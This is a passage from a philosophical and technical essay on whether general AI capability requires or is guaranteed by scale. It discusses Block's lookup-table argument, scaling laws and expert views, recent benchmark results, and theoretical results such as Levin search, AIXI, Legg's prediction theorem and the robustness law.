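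Block answers that accepting the amendment means accepting his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on the inner process. He adds that if an intelligent system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, his machine, or some variant of it, may qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since human minds may also rely on methods that would become unworkable on long enough problems.

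His first point is fair, but defenders of the test can agree that the inner process matters and still say that a long conversation is excellent evidence about it. The dilemma has more force, because growth can only be measured across conversations of different lengths, and a table built for one hour has just one size. Aaronson's criterion works best as a comparison between two ways of extending a system. Adding a minute to Aunt Bertha's conversation requires a vastly larger table, while a person needs hardly anything more to keep talking for another minute.

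Block also doubts that avoiding the explosion is enough for intelligence. He imagines a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in someone's body and uses the results to control a robot. The computer could run for years without growing, but Block suspects that it would not itself be thinking. Few people would find this as obvious as his conclusion about the lookup table. Shieber reports that in 2002 Block told him the claim about such simulations goes too far.

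### Who did the thinking

Something had to produce the enormous number of good answers in the table. McDermott argues that if people did, the table is only a recording of their thoughts. He begins with an actor who secretly answers the judge as Aunt Bertha, which is obviously cheating. If a crowd of actors instead records answers to every possible next remark, and the machine plays back the one that fits, the judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The crowd could stay two remarks ahead, then three, and finally record the whole conversation tree in advance, but the answers would not stop being the actors' at any stage. McDermott concludes that a table compiled by people should be disqualified from the test.

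He then challenges Block's claim that the table is unintelligent by describing another way to make it. He supposes that cognitive science succeeds and someone writes a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. The program repeatedly reads a remark, works out a reply from its stored knowledge and updates that knowledge. A compiler, which is software that translates and optimises programs, can calculate parts of a program in advance when the inputs are known. It could go through every possible remark, calculate the reply and the updated knowledge, and then do the same for every possible next remark. The conversation has a time limit, so the process would end. The result would be a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that", which is equivalent to Block's table.

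Every step of this conversion preserves the program's behaviour. McDermott sees no plausible step at which the program would stop being intelligent, so he thinks anyone who considers the original program intelligent cannot simply deny that the table is. The original program stored the name of Aunt Bertha's husband in one place, whereas the table spreads it across a huge number of replies.

This argument has two problems. The absence of a sharp boundary does not show that the two ends are alike, since a person can go bald one hair at a time. More seriously, to calculate a reply in advance, the compiler has to carry out the same steps the model would have used. If those steps amount to thinking in the original program, the thinking happens while the compiler fills the table, and the table then replays the results, just as it would replay the actors' answers. McDermott's objection to the actors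 therefore seems to apply to the conversion too, although he calls the conversion mindless.

Storing answers in a lookup table doesn't remove the need for computation. The table needs very little work to answer a question because something has already worked out the answers to every possible question, including those nobody will ask. Only a table produced by chance would avoid that computation, and almost every such table contains gibberish.

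### Capable or intelligent

Shieber explains the disagreement about behaviour with two analogies. Critics of the Turing test think intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a healthy person can fake the symptoms. Defenders of the test think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. Someone who speaks perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking it, because speaking that way is all there is to being fluent.

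General capability is closer to fluency, because it concerns only what a system can do. A table with the right entries could perform any task that fits within its time limit. Block argues that it could also control a robot, because even finely digitised senses allow only a finite number of possible experiences in a finite time. McDermott is less confident about the robot, because its designers would have to anticipate everything that might happen nearby, including a jet flying overhead. For typed tasks, though, a table could exceed human ability. McDermott points out that some possible table gives a proof or a counterexample for every mathematical conjecture that people care about.

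General capability also requires learning, which is a harder case. If the judge teaches Aunt Bertha a new card game, her later replies will follow its rules, because the team wrote a branch for that lesson. She behaves as if she had learned, but the table has not changed, and the next conversation will start with no trace of the game. McDermott replies that any program would forget in the same way if someone reset it every hour. To learn as people do, the table would need enough branches to cover a whole working life, which makes its size even more absurd.

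By a purely behavioural standard, a sufficiently large table could in principle be generally capable. This supports only a weak sufficiency claim, because the table also needs a method for filling in the right answers. A table with random entries would fail even if it were larger. Whether the successful table would also be intelligent depends on premise 3, but we can know what it could do without settling that.

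### Whether language models are lookup tables

Critics sometimes suggest that language models are smaller Blockheads. A model learns from trillions of tokens of human writing, so it may answer a question by finding similar text and repeating what a person once wrote. If so, most of the credit for its answers would belong to the people who wrote its training text.

A language model is too small to be a literal lookup table. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking takes up 594 GB, or about 5 × 10¹² bits, while even 600 characters of questioning can take some 10¹⁸⁰ plausible forms. The model can reply to any of them, so it has to calculate its replies from parameters that it also uses for other questions, which a pure lookup table never does.

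The model's weights are too small to hold all its training text, so the model can't simply be a store of that text with a flexible way of searching it. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 62 trillion characters at four characters per token. Compressed to one bit per character, this text would take up nearly 8 TB, about 13 times the size of the weights. For Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio is over 900. Developers repeat some text in training, so the amount of distinct text is smaller, but the weights must still discard most of the detail or replace it with patterns that apply to many passages.

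According to McDermott, David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed in the late 1990s that the Turing test should also require a machine to be of reasonable size, so that it would have to compress its information about the world. Language models meet this requirement far better than Blockhead does. But compression comes in degrees, and a model might compress common patterns well while reproducing rare passages word for word. Models do sometimes output exact parts of their training text.

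In a 2024 discussion of the Blockhead comparison, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner accept that language models memorise some of their training data. They do not think this explains everything the models can do, since models also combine what they have learned in new ways. How far this flexibility extends is an empirical question, and researchers can't settle it with good scores on familiar questions. They need to test models on problems absent from the training data and, ideally, look inside the models as well, as Block's argument implies.

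In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to zero after 112, much as a clock starts again after twelve. The network saw only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised these pairs and did badly on the rest, but after much more training it gave the right answer for nearly all the pairs it had never seen. Its weights showed that it was representing the numbers as rotations around a circle and combining the rotations to find the sum. It had replaced something like a lookup table with a method of calculation. Modular addition has a short exact rule, though, and most of what people talk about does not, so a large language model may well calculate in some subjects and mostly recall in others.

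## Whether scale suffices at sizes that can be built

A lookup table for long conversations could never exist, so the case for sufficiency at a feasible size has to rest on something else. The main argument is about prediction. The method is to train a neural network to predict human text, and the resource is training compute, which developers spend on more parameters and more text together. The argument has four premises:

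1. Predicting human text well enough requires the abilities that people used to write it.
2. Prediction error keeps falling as training compute grows.
3. Once a model knows the surface patterns of text, it can reduce its error much further only by learning those abilities.
4. People could assemble the data, money and electricity to train a model that predicts well enough.

If all four premises are true, language models above some affordable size will be generally capable. Without the fourth, scale would suffice only in principle.

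### What a model has to learn to predict text

Gwern explains the first and third premises by following a model that predicts text one character at a time. Its error is measured in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The figures are illustrative, and Gwern based them on watching small networks train.

| Error (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
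|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so it treats every possible character as equally likely |
| About 5 | How common each letter is and how often spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | Enough grammar and style to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a person, on Gwern's estimate |

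The early gains are large and easy, but later even serious mistakes barely affect the average loss. In Gwern's example, a model that has to guess whether "Janelle" is a "he" or a "she" loses one bit. The sentence has 73 characters, so the mistake adds only about 0.014 bits per character, though any reader would notice it. Describing someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because removing them takes logic, common sense and an understanding of other people's motives.

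Gwern then asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicted the next character of every text as well as a person could. This is a much stricter condition than matching a person's average error, which small models that are nowhere near generally capable have already done. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with models on ordinary web text in two experiments. People did worse than GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), both at guessing the next token and at judging how likely it was.

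One likely reason is that models store more general knowledge than people do, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out. A model that knows thousands of names and stock phrases can have a lower average error than a person and still plan badly. The finding also undermines Gwern's estimate of the compute needed for human-level prediction, which assumed that people predict text better than GPT-3.

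The first premise is still plausible if "well enough" means as well as a person on every passage, including those that depend on a proof or a plan. But scaling laws predict average error, so developers can't use them to work out when a model will reach that standard.

### Whether lower error brings new abilities

The second premise has good support over the range researchers have tested. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite power laws for image, sound and language models with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, so ten times the compute lowers the error by 15% to 55%. No experiment can show that the trend continues indefinitely, but for the argument to work, the trend only has to continue far enough.

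The third premise is harder to establish because a model could in principle reduce its error by memorising more text. Gwern accepts that memorising works best at first, since a network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But web text contains far too many sums to store, so after enough examples the general method can predict them using less space. The small network that learned modular addition also memorised answers before it learned a general method. Gwern's explanation works best for skills that help predict many passages. Gwern admits that rare problems may provide too few examples for a model to do better than memorise the answers.

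Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the general idea the compression hypothesis, which holds that a model predicts unseen text well because it has found a compact description of the process that produced the text. As direct evidence, they cite a model trained on moves in the board game Othello that developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose its moves. But Othello has a few exact rules, and it is much less clear that models form and use such representations of a business negotiation or a medical diagnosis.

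GPT-3 illustrates the complaint that nobody says in advance which abilities will appear. Its loss was only about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, yet it had an unexpected ability to pick up tasks from its prompt. Gwern describes its loss as about half of GPT-2's, 1.73 against 3.3, but the first figure uses natural logarithms and the second uses logarithms to base 2. The scaling curve implied that a thousand times more compute would reduce the loss by another 28%, which could bring more unexpected abilities or none.

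Some of the surprise may come from how researchers score tests. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin discuss work by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who found that sudden jumps in arithmetic ability disappeared when they gave credit for partly correct answers. Steady improvement on individual digits looks like a sudden jump when only fully correct answers count. For example, if a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. When its accuracy per digit rises to 90%, it gets the whole answer right 59% of the time.

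If progress is steadier than it looks, forecasts should be possible, and a few people have made them. In 2020 Gwern judged from the graphs that models would master WinoGrande, a test of common sense, by 10 trillion parameters. In 2022 Boaz Barak quoted a rough estimate by the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that 1 to 10 trillion parameters would be enough for expert performance on 80% of the tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests. These forecasts specify a size and a result, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend. But they are forecasts of test scores, which a model could reach without being generally capable.

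### Whether the required size is affordable

Gwern himself worried that the argument seemed too easy. Computer scientists know of methods that can solve almost any problem in theory, but some would need computers bigger than the universe. Text prediction might have been one of these. GPT-3 made this less likely, because such a method would do nothing useful at an affordable size. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars, did useful work and had about the error that the scaling curve predicted. But its success doesn't show how much larger a model would have to be for general intelligence.

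Barak tried to put a price on it in 2022. He guessed that a model with 10 to 100 trillion parameters might do the work of an above-average employee in many remote jobs. A larger model also needs proportionally more training text, so ten times the parameters means about a hundred times the training compute. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, which he rounded to 0.1 trillion parameters, he estimated

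training cost ≈ $500 million × (trillions of parameters)².

By this estimate, training a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost $50 billion, and training one with 100 trillion would cost $5 trillion. Barak thought a system costing more than $100 billion to train might never be built. Running the smaller model in place of a worker would also have cost $100 to $1,000 an hour.

Prices have fallen quickly since then. *Что будет после AGI*, a Russian news report from November 2026, summarises an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, who estimates that computing power per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year, and the efficiency of training algorithms by 3 to 6 times a year. Even at the lower rate for algorithms, a training run that would have cost $5 trillion in 2022 would cost about $12 billion four years later. That would bring Barak's upper estimate within reach of the largest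 companies, if the efficiency gains carry over to such large models. But most of the saving comes from better algorithms, so the claim that scale suffices at this price depends on improved methods that nobody had in 2022.

The supply of text may limit scale more than money does. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that about 20 training tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of compute. At that ratio, a 10-trillion-parameter model would need 200 trillion tokens, about thirteen times as many as Kimi K2 was trained on. Barak pointed out that even eight billion people can write only a limited amount of new text, and suggested adding video and simulated environments as training data.

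Developers' main response has been reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. This produces new training material as long as there are tasks whose results can be scored reliably. A model trained this way learns to reach goals as well as to predict what people wrote, so the four premises no longer describe the whole method. Supporters of the argument need a further premise, that skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to other work.

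### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun doubts that larger language models will reach human-level intelligence. He argues mainly that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world, and that producing one token after another is a poor way to plan. He wants systems to learn an abstract model of how the world changes, largely from video and other sensory data, and to choose actions by predicting their consequences.

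LeCun argues that small errors accumulate from token to token, as in Barak's twenty-step conversation. He assumes that a model never recovers from an error, which is too strong, since current models often notice and correct mistakes in their working.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* identifies a different problem, which arises in training. When a model learns from a worked answer, it sees all the correct earlier steps before it predicts the next one. It may therefore learn to continue a plan someone else started without learning how to choose the first step. The paper attributes this failure to the training task, not to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. This supports LeCun's suspicion of next-token prediction, but it doesn't show that the problem can't be fixed. The paper also discusses earlier work arguing that some otherwise unlearnable tasks become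 learnable when the training text spells out the intermediate steps.

LeCun's point about the physical world matters less if general capability covers only cognitive tasks. It would still matter if people rely on physical understanding even in office work, which is plausible but hard to measure.

### Sutskever and Amodei on what is missing

Ilya Sutskever helped lead OpenAI's early work on scaling. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field now needed new ideas again. He did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

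Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He suspected that companies make the problem worse by designing training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to pass. He also argued that evolution can't fully explain people's advantage, because people learn mathematics and programming well, and our ancestors did neither.

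Headlines about the end of scaling went further than he did. Two days after its first report, The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) added his clarification that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. He therefore accepts that error and test scores will go on improving, and denies that this will be enough. Nor does he think that research is cheap. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has reportedly raised $8 billion, according to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

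Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is much more confident. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he still held the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which he wrote down in 2017. In it, he lists seven things that matter: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal that training can keep pursuing at any scale, and two conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. He holds that clever new techniques matter little beyond these. He is therefore claiming that scale suffices when the other conditions are also met, since by his own account enormous compute spent on narrow data would fail.

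Amodei said that pre-training, the text-prediction stage, was still bringing gains, and that reinforcement learning followed a similar pattern. Scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of training time. If ten times the training adds ten points, the next ten points take another tenfold increase. Patel noted that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known.

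Patel also raised the objection that a system with a human ability to learn would not need special training environments to master Excel or a web browser. He associated this objection with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that the aim is not to teach every skill separately. He recalled that GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, generalised poorly, while GPT-2 did better because its text came from all over the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better in the same way as it covers more kinds of task. He concedes that models need far more text than a person ever reads, and calls this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter.

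Amodei gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed half of the remaining doubt to events such as a war over Taiwan, and half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He said skills already carry over to such tasks to a substantial degree. Sutskever says they carry over badly, and experiments could measure how well they do.

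In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a position closer to Amodei's. According to Business Today's *No one is prepared for the consequences*, he expected that further jumps in capability could be as large as the recent ones, or larger. He also wrote that confidence in safety should limit scaling, which would make little sense if he thought scaling had stopped working. Genewein is more cautious, writing that scaling still brings gains but faces a shortage of good data and diminishing returns, and does not guarantee every ability that superintelligence would need. He adds that researchers disagree about whether present designs can overcome their weakness at learning continually. LeCun, Sutskever and Amodei have all founded companies that depend on their being right, so their confidence is weak evidence by itself.

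### How models have done on the hardest tests

Critics of scaling have often pointed to tests that people pass and language models fail. The best known is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet designed in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Its third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026.

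By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The lower score is fairer for comparing models.

Progress in mathematics was similar. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but corrections cannot plausibly account for most of such a large rise.

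These results refute the claim that systems built on language models would never pass such tests. They are much weaker evidence that scale caused the improvement, because developers also changed their training data, expanded reinforcement learning and gave models more time to reason between the early and late scores. The 37-point gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses involved no change in parameters. If Sutskever is right that companies train with tests in mind, some of the improvement may not extend to other unfamiliar tasks.

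To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would have to train models of different sizes in the same way and test them on tasks that none had been trained on. Kaplan and colleagues did something like this for prediction error, but their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters.

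## Whether any possible general system must be large

The strongest form of the claim that scale is necessary covers every possible machine, including those that use methods nobody has invented. Experiments with existing models can't test this claim because they leave out those methods, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics. Some of it counts against the claim, because a few programs short enough to print on one page can solve very wide classes of problems given enough time.

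### Levin search

The mathematician Leonid Levin published the best-known of these programs in 1973. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying. Levin search tries out every possible program and gives the shorter ones more time. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that works in phases, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

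1. List every program shorter than i bits.
2. Run each program for 2^(i−l) steps, where l is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's time.
3. Check everything the programs print, and stop if any of it is a correct solution.
4. Otherwise begin the next phase, in which every program gets twice as long.

Suppose a program of l bits would solve the problem in t steps, including the check. It gets enough time once 2^(i−l) reaches t, so i has to be about l + log₂ t. With a suitable way of encoding programs, a whole phase takes at most about 2^i steps, and all the earlier phases together take about as many again. Apart from a small constant factor, the total is

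search time ≈ 2^l × t.

If the program has 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, Levin search takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹ times as long as running the program. Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each operation counts as one step and the program runs for a million steps, Levin search could use that many operations to find a program of about 60 bits, less than eight characters of text.

In principle, a tiny program can solve any problem that some program can solve, as long as the answers can be checked. It uses almost no parameters and no training data, but an impractical amount of inference compute.

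### Hutter's algorithm and AIXI

Many problems have no quick check. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two large grids of numbers, where, as far as he knew, checking the answer takes about as much work as calculating it. His own algorithm needs only a formal specification of the problem. It runs three processes side by side:

- One uses 10% of the computing time to go through all possible proofs, looking for any which establish that some program solves the problem within some time limit.
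- Another uses 10% to calculate those time limits for the case at hand.
- The third uses the remaining 80% to run whichever proven program currently has the lowest limit.

The main difference from Levin search, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, is that Hutter's algorithm searches through proofs instead of programs. Let p be any program that provably solves the problem, and t(x) a provable limit on its running time for input x. Hutter's algorithm then takes at most

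5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c

steps, where d and c depend on p but not on x. If t(x) is quick to calculate, the algorithm is at most about five times slower than p on large enough inputs. This holds even if p is enormous. Hutter concludes that looking for longer programs can save only a finite number of steps.

That finite number of steps can be more than any computer could ever perform. The constant c doubles with every extra bit in the proof, and for a proof of only 1,000 bits Hutter's formula gives roughly 10³⁰⁹ steps. He calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous". He also says that the theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems. Most of what people do at work, such as writing a good reference letter, has no formal specification.

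Hutter's best-known idea, AIXI, is a mathematical model of an ideal agent for more open-ended situations. The agent receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI can be defined in one line, but no computer can run it. Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run, which he describes as superior to any other agent limited to time t and size l. Its computing time is of the order of t × 2^l. If the size limit is one megabyte, or 8 million bits, 2^l has about 2.4 million digits.

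### Very small universal machines

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of unlimited length and a head that reads one symbol at a time. A fixed table of rules specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any computer can, if the right program is on its tape.

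Universal Turing machines can be tiny. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) cites one with 3 states and 9 symbols. Its table needs at most 27 rules. Each rule picks one of 9 symbols, one of 2 directions and one of 3 states, which gives 54 options, so the whole table takes about 155 bits, or 20 bytes.

If a generally capable program exists, whatever its size, this machine could run it from its tape. The claim that general intelligence needs many parameters is therefore false in principle if external storage doesn't count. But the tape would then hold everything that makes the system capable. The strongest necessity claim is interesting only if it covers all the information the system starts with, wherever the system keeps it.

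A system's size also depends on whether it is measured before or after learning. A forum post, *thoughts on hardware limits to prevent agi*, guesses that 64 KiB of machine code would be enough for a program that trains and runs a transformer. That is plausible, because the instructions for training a network are short and repetitive. Nearly all the information in a trained model comes from its data, so a small program can produce a huge system.

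### Legg's theorem on prediction

Levin search can produce any number of wrong answers, because the check rejects them. A predictor has to answer before the next item appears, and this makes it possible to prove that some predictors must be large. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some finite number of digits, it never makes another mistake. Legg proved that

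a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n has a complexity of at least n − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on n. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any predictor and write a program that runs it on the sequence so far, then prints the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong.
2. This program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.
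3. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n. The predictor's own complexity must then be at least about n.

Making the predictor random doesn't help, because the program can print whichever digit the predictor gives a lower probability, and the predictor will do no better than chance. Legg also showed that the bound is nearly exact, since a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn all these sequences.

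The theorem allows the predictor unlimited time and data, so it does constrain possible methods. It is weak as an argument for scale because it covers only predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A single complex sequence does not always need a complex predictor. For example, a predictor that always answers 0 can learn a sequence that starts with a billion random digits and continues with zeros forever. Legg did prove, however, that some individual sequences need complex predictors.

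People could not meet Legg's requirement either, except for very small n. A short program can print random-looking digits that no person could learn to predict by watching. Human-level generality is the ability to predict and act well in the situations people deal with, and the theorem does not establish how complex a predictor for those situations must be.

The bound on length also depends on including sequences that take arbitrarily long to calculate. Suppose every sequence comes from a program of at most n bits that prints each digit within a known time limit. A short predictor can then run all of these programs, discard any that are late or wrong, and use the first one left to predict the next digit. It makes only finitely many mistakes, because each mistake eliminates a program. Its code can be far shorter than n bits, but it does about 2^n times as much work as a single program. Legg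 points out that his theorem carries over to measures of complexity that count computing time. This predictor is complex by such a measure because it takes so long to run.

### How much a memory can hold

A simpler argument concerns facts. A memory of b bits can be in only 2^b different states. Suppose a system has to answer M unrelated questions from memory, each with k equally likely answers. There are k^M possible sets of correct answers, and each set needs its own memory state, because two sets that shared one would produce the same replies, and some of those would be wrong. So

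b ≥ M × log₂ k.

A random ten-digit telephone number, for example, takes about 33 bits to store. Intel's 286 chip from 1982 could use at most 16 MB of memory, enough for about 4 million such numbers. No future method could store 5 million of them in that space.

The bound applies only to facts that the system can't calculate or look up. A system that can multiply doesn't need to store the product of every pair of numbers, and one with a telephone directory needs to remember only how to use it. Calculating the minimum number of parameters would require knowing how many unrelated facts general capability takes and measuring how many bits each parameter can hold.

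### Fitting data smoothly

Another argument for size is that a network may need many parameters to fit data smoothly, without sharp changes in its output. Fitting n data points exactly usually takes about n parameters, one for each equation that has to hold. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting them smoothly can take far more.

They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. A small constant makes a network robust, because an image classifier with one cannot change its answer sharply when someone alters a few pixels slightly. If each data point has d dimensions and the network has p parameters, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, the result is

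Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd ÷ p).

Keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 therefore takes about nd parameters. A standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each. Fitting them takes about 60,000 parameters by the usual rule, but at that size the constant would be at least about 28. Reducing it to 1 would take 47 million parameters.

The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value almost everywhere. If each label is randomly 1 or −1, the probability that a given function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the formula.

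Bubeck and Sellke also proved that the limit applies to any small network that fits the data, even one distilled from a much larger network, unless the larger network was exponentially large. The result therefore concerns the parameters of the finished model as well as those needed to create it.

Applying the formula to real images involves a lot of guesswork, because pixels are related and the effective number of dimensions is much smaller than the number of pixels. For the digits, the paper estimates that robust models need 1 to 10 million parameters. This is roughly right, since in the experiments it cites, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million larger images, the paper suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, well above the size of the robust networks of the time. But it also mentions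 an estimate that ImageNet has only about 40 effective dimensions, which would reduce the requirement to about 560 million parameters, a size those networks had already reached. The paper calls this discussion "highly speculative".

Later work has narrowed the result. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for general distributions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to common measures of classification error and a bound of order n^(1/d) for any data within a limited range. For the handwritten digits, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so this bound rules out almost nothing.

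The theorem also covers only models that fit their training data closely enough to memorise some of its random noise. Developers can avoid this memorisation by stopping training earlier. Kimi K2 was trained on about 15 tokens for every parameter. By the usual rule, that is too few parameters to fit every token exactly, let alone smoothly. The theorem is good evidence that one useful property can require a large model, but a generally capable system might not need that property.

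### Trading size for time

A complete lookup table, which stores every answer, and Levin search, which stores almost nothing, are opposite extremes. Useful systems lie somewhere between them.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, describe how learning moves a system away from the search end. They consider tasks with automatic checks, where an unlimited search always succeeds and the only benefit of learning is speed. Their main result is

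log₂(speed-up) = number of bits that the training data and the solution have in common.

Every relevant bit the system has learned can therefore halve its search. The table below applies this to a 1,000-bit program that runs for a million steps, on a computer that performs 10¹⁴ steps a second.

| Relevant bits already learned | Search, as a multiple of the program's running time | Time to find a solution |
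|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁸⁵ years |
| 500 | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 10¹³⁵ years |
| 900 | 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁴ years |
| 950 | 10¹⁵ | 130 days |
| 980 | 10⁶ | 0.01 seconds |

Replacing stored knowledge with blind search makes a system enormously slower for a small reduction in size. With as much computation as Kimi K2's training run, blind search can replace only about 60 bits of knowledge, and a million times as much computation would replace only 20 more. Blind search is therefore a poor way to make a practical system small. Finding a good method can be extremely effective, because a little computation can then save an enormous amount of storage, as it does in the method for adding twenty numbers.

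The amount of knowledge worth storing depends on how complex the world is. Achille and Soatto prove that if the tasks and the training data both come from a process whose shortest description is K bits long, learning can speed up the search for solutions by at most a factor of 2^K. In a simple world, a small system could soon learn everything useful. They point out that scaling curves for language models have not levelled off, which suggests that K is large for human text. The curves cannot show how large K is, or how much of that information general capability requires.

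They also warn that a system with unlimited compute could do well on every checkable task without learning anything, and call such systems "savants". They propose measuring success per unit of time instead. Accounting for time also makes the necessity claim more useful, because what matters is the size of the smallest generally capable system that answers at a practical speed. None of these theorems gives that size. They put limits on a program's length, its stored facts or its smoothness, and nobody has worked out how much of any of these is needed for human-level generality.

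### Whether old computers were fast enough

Some researchers have thought a general system could need very little computation. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to match people, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. His main example was chess, where he said programs made up for missing mechanisms with up to many millions of times as much computation. He expected better understanding to produce human-level programs that needed far less.

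The phone that won the tournament in Buenos Aires two years later fits that prediction, although its programmers had not discovered how people play. The board game Go fits it less well. McCarthy called the weakness of Go programs "scandalous" and blamed a failure to understand how people divide up a position. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016, it used large neural networks and a great deal of computation.

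McCarthy's argument also doesn't show that there was a method that would work on a computer from 1977, which may have had far less processing power than a brain. If people do a task better than computers, it follows only that an efficient method exists for a human brain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has gone further, saying that a superintelligence could probably get a 286 computer to think as well and as fast as a person (quoted in Byrnes 2023, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*). He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could eventually do the same on a home computer from 1995, though coming close might take them a hundred or a thousand years. He was estimating what is possible in principle.

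Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim. He suspects that 16 MB is too little room for the knowledge a person uses, and that a 286 is too slow to work out the missing knowledge when it needs it. The first point applies the memory bound, but it depends on a guess about how much knowledge is required. Another objection he finds plausible is that a 286 could not perform even a few operations on every pixel of a video feed. That objection is weaker, because human eyes see sharply only in a small central area, and a program could likewise examine a small part of each image. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a gaming computer from 2023 could run a human-level system at human speed, based mainly on estimates of what the brain does.

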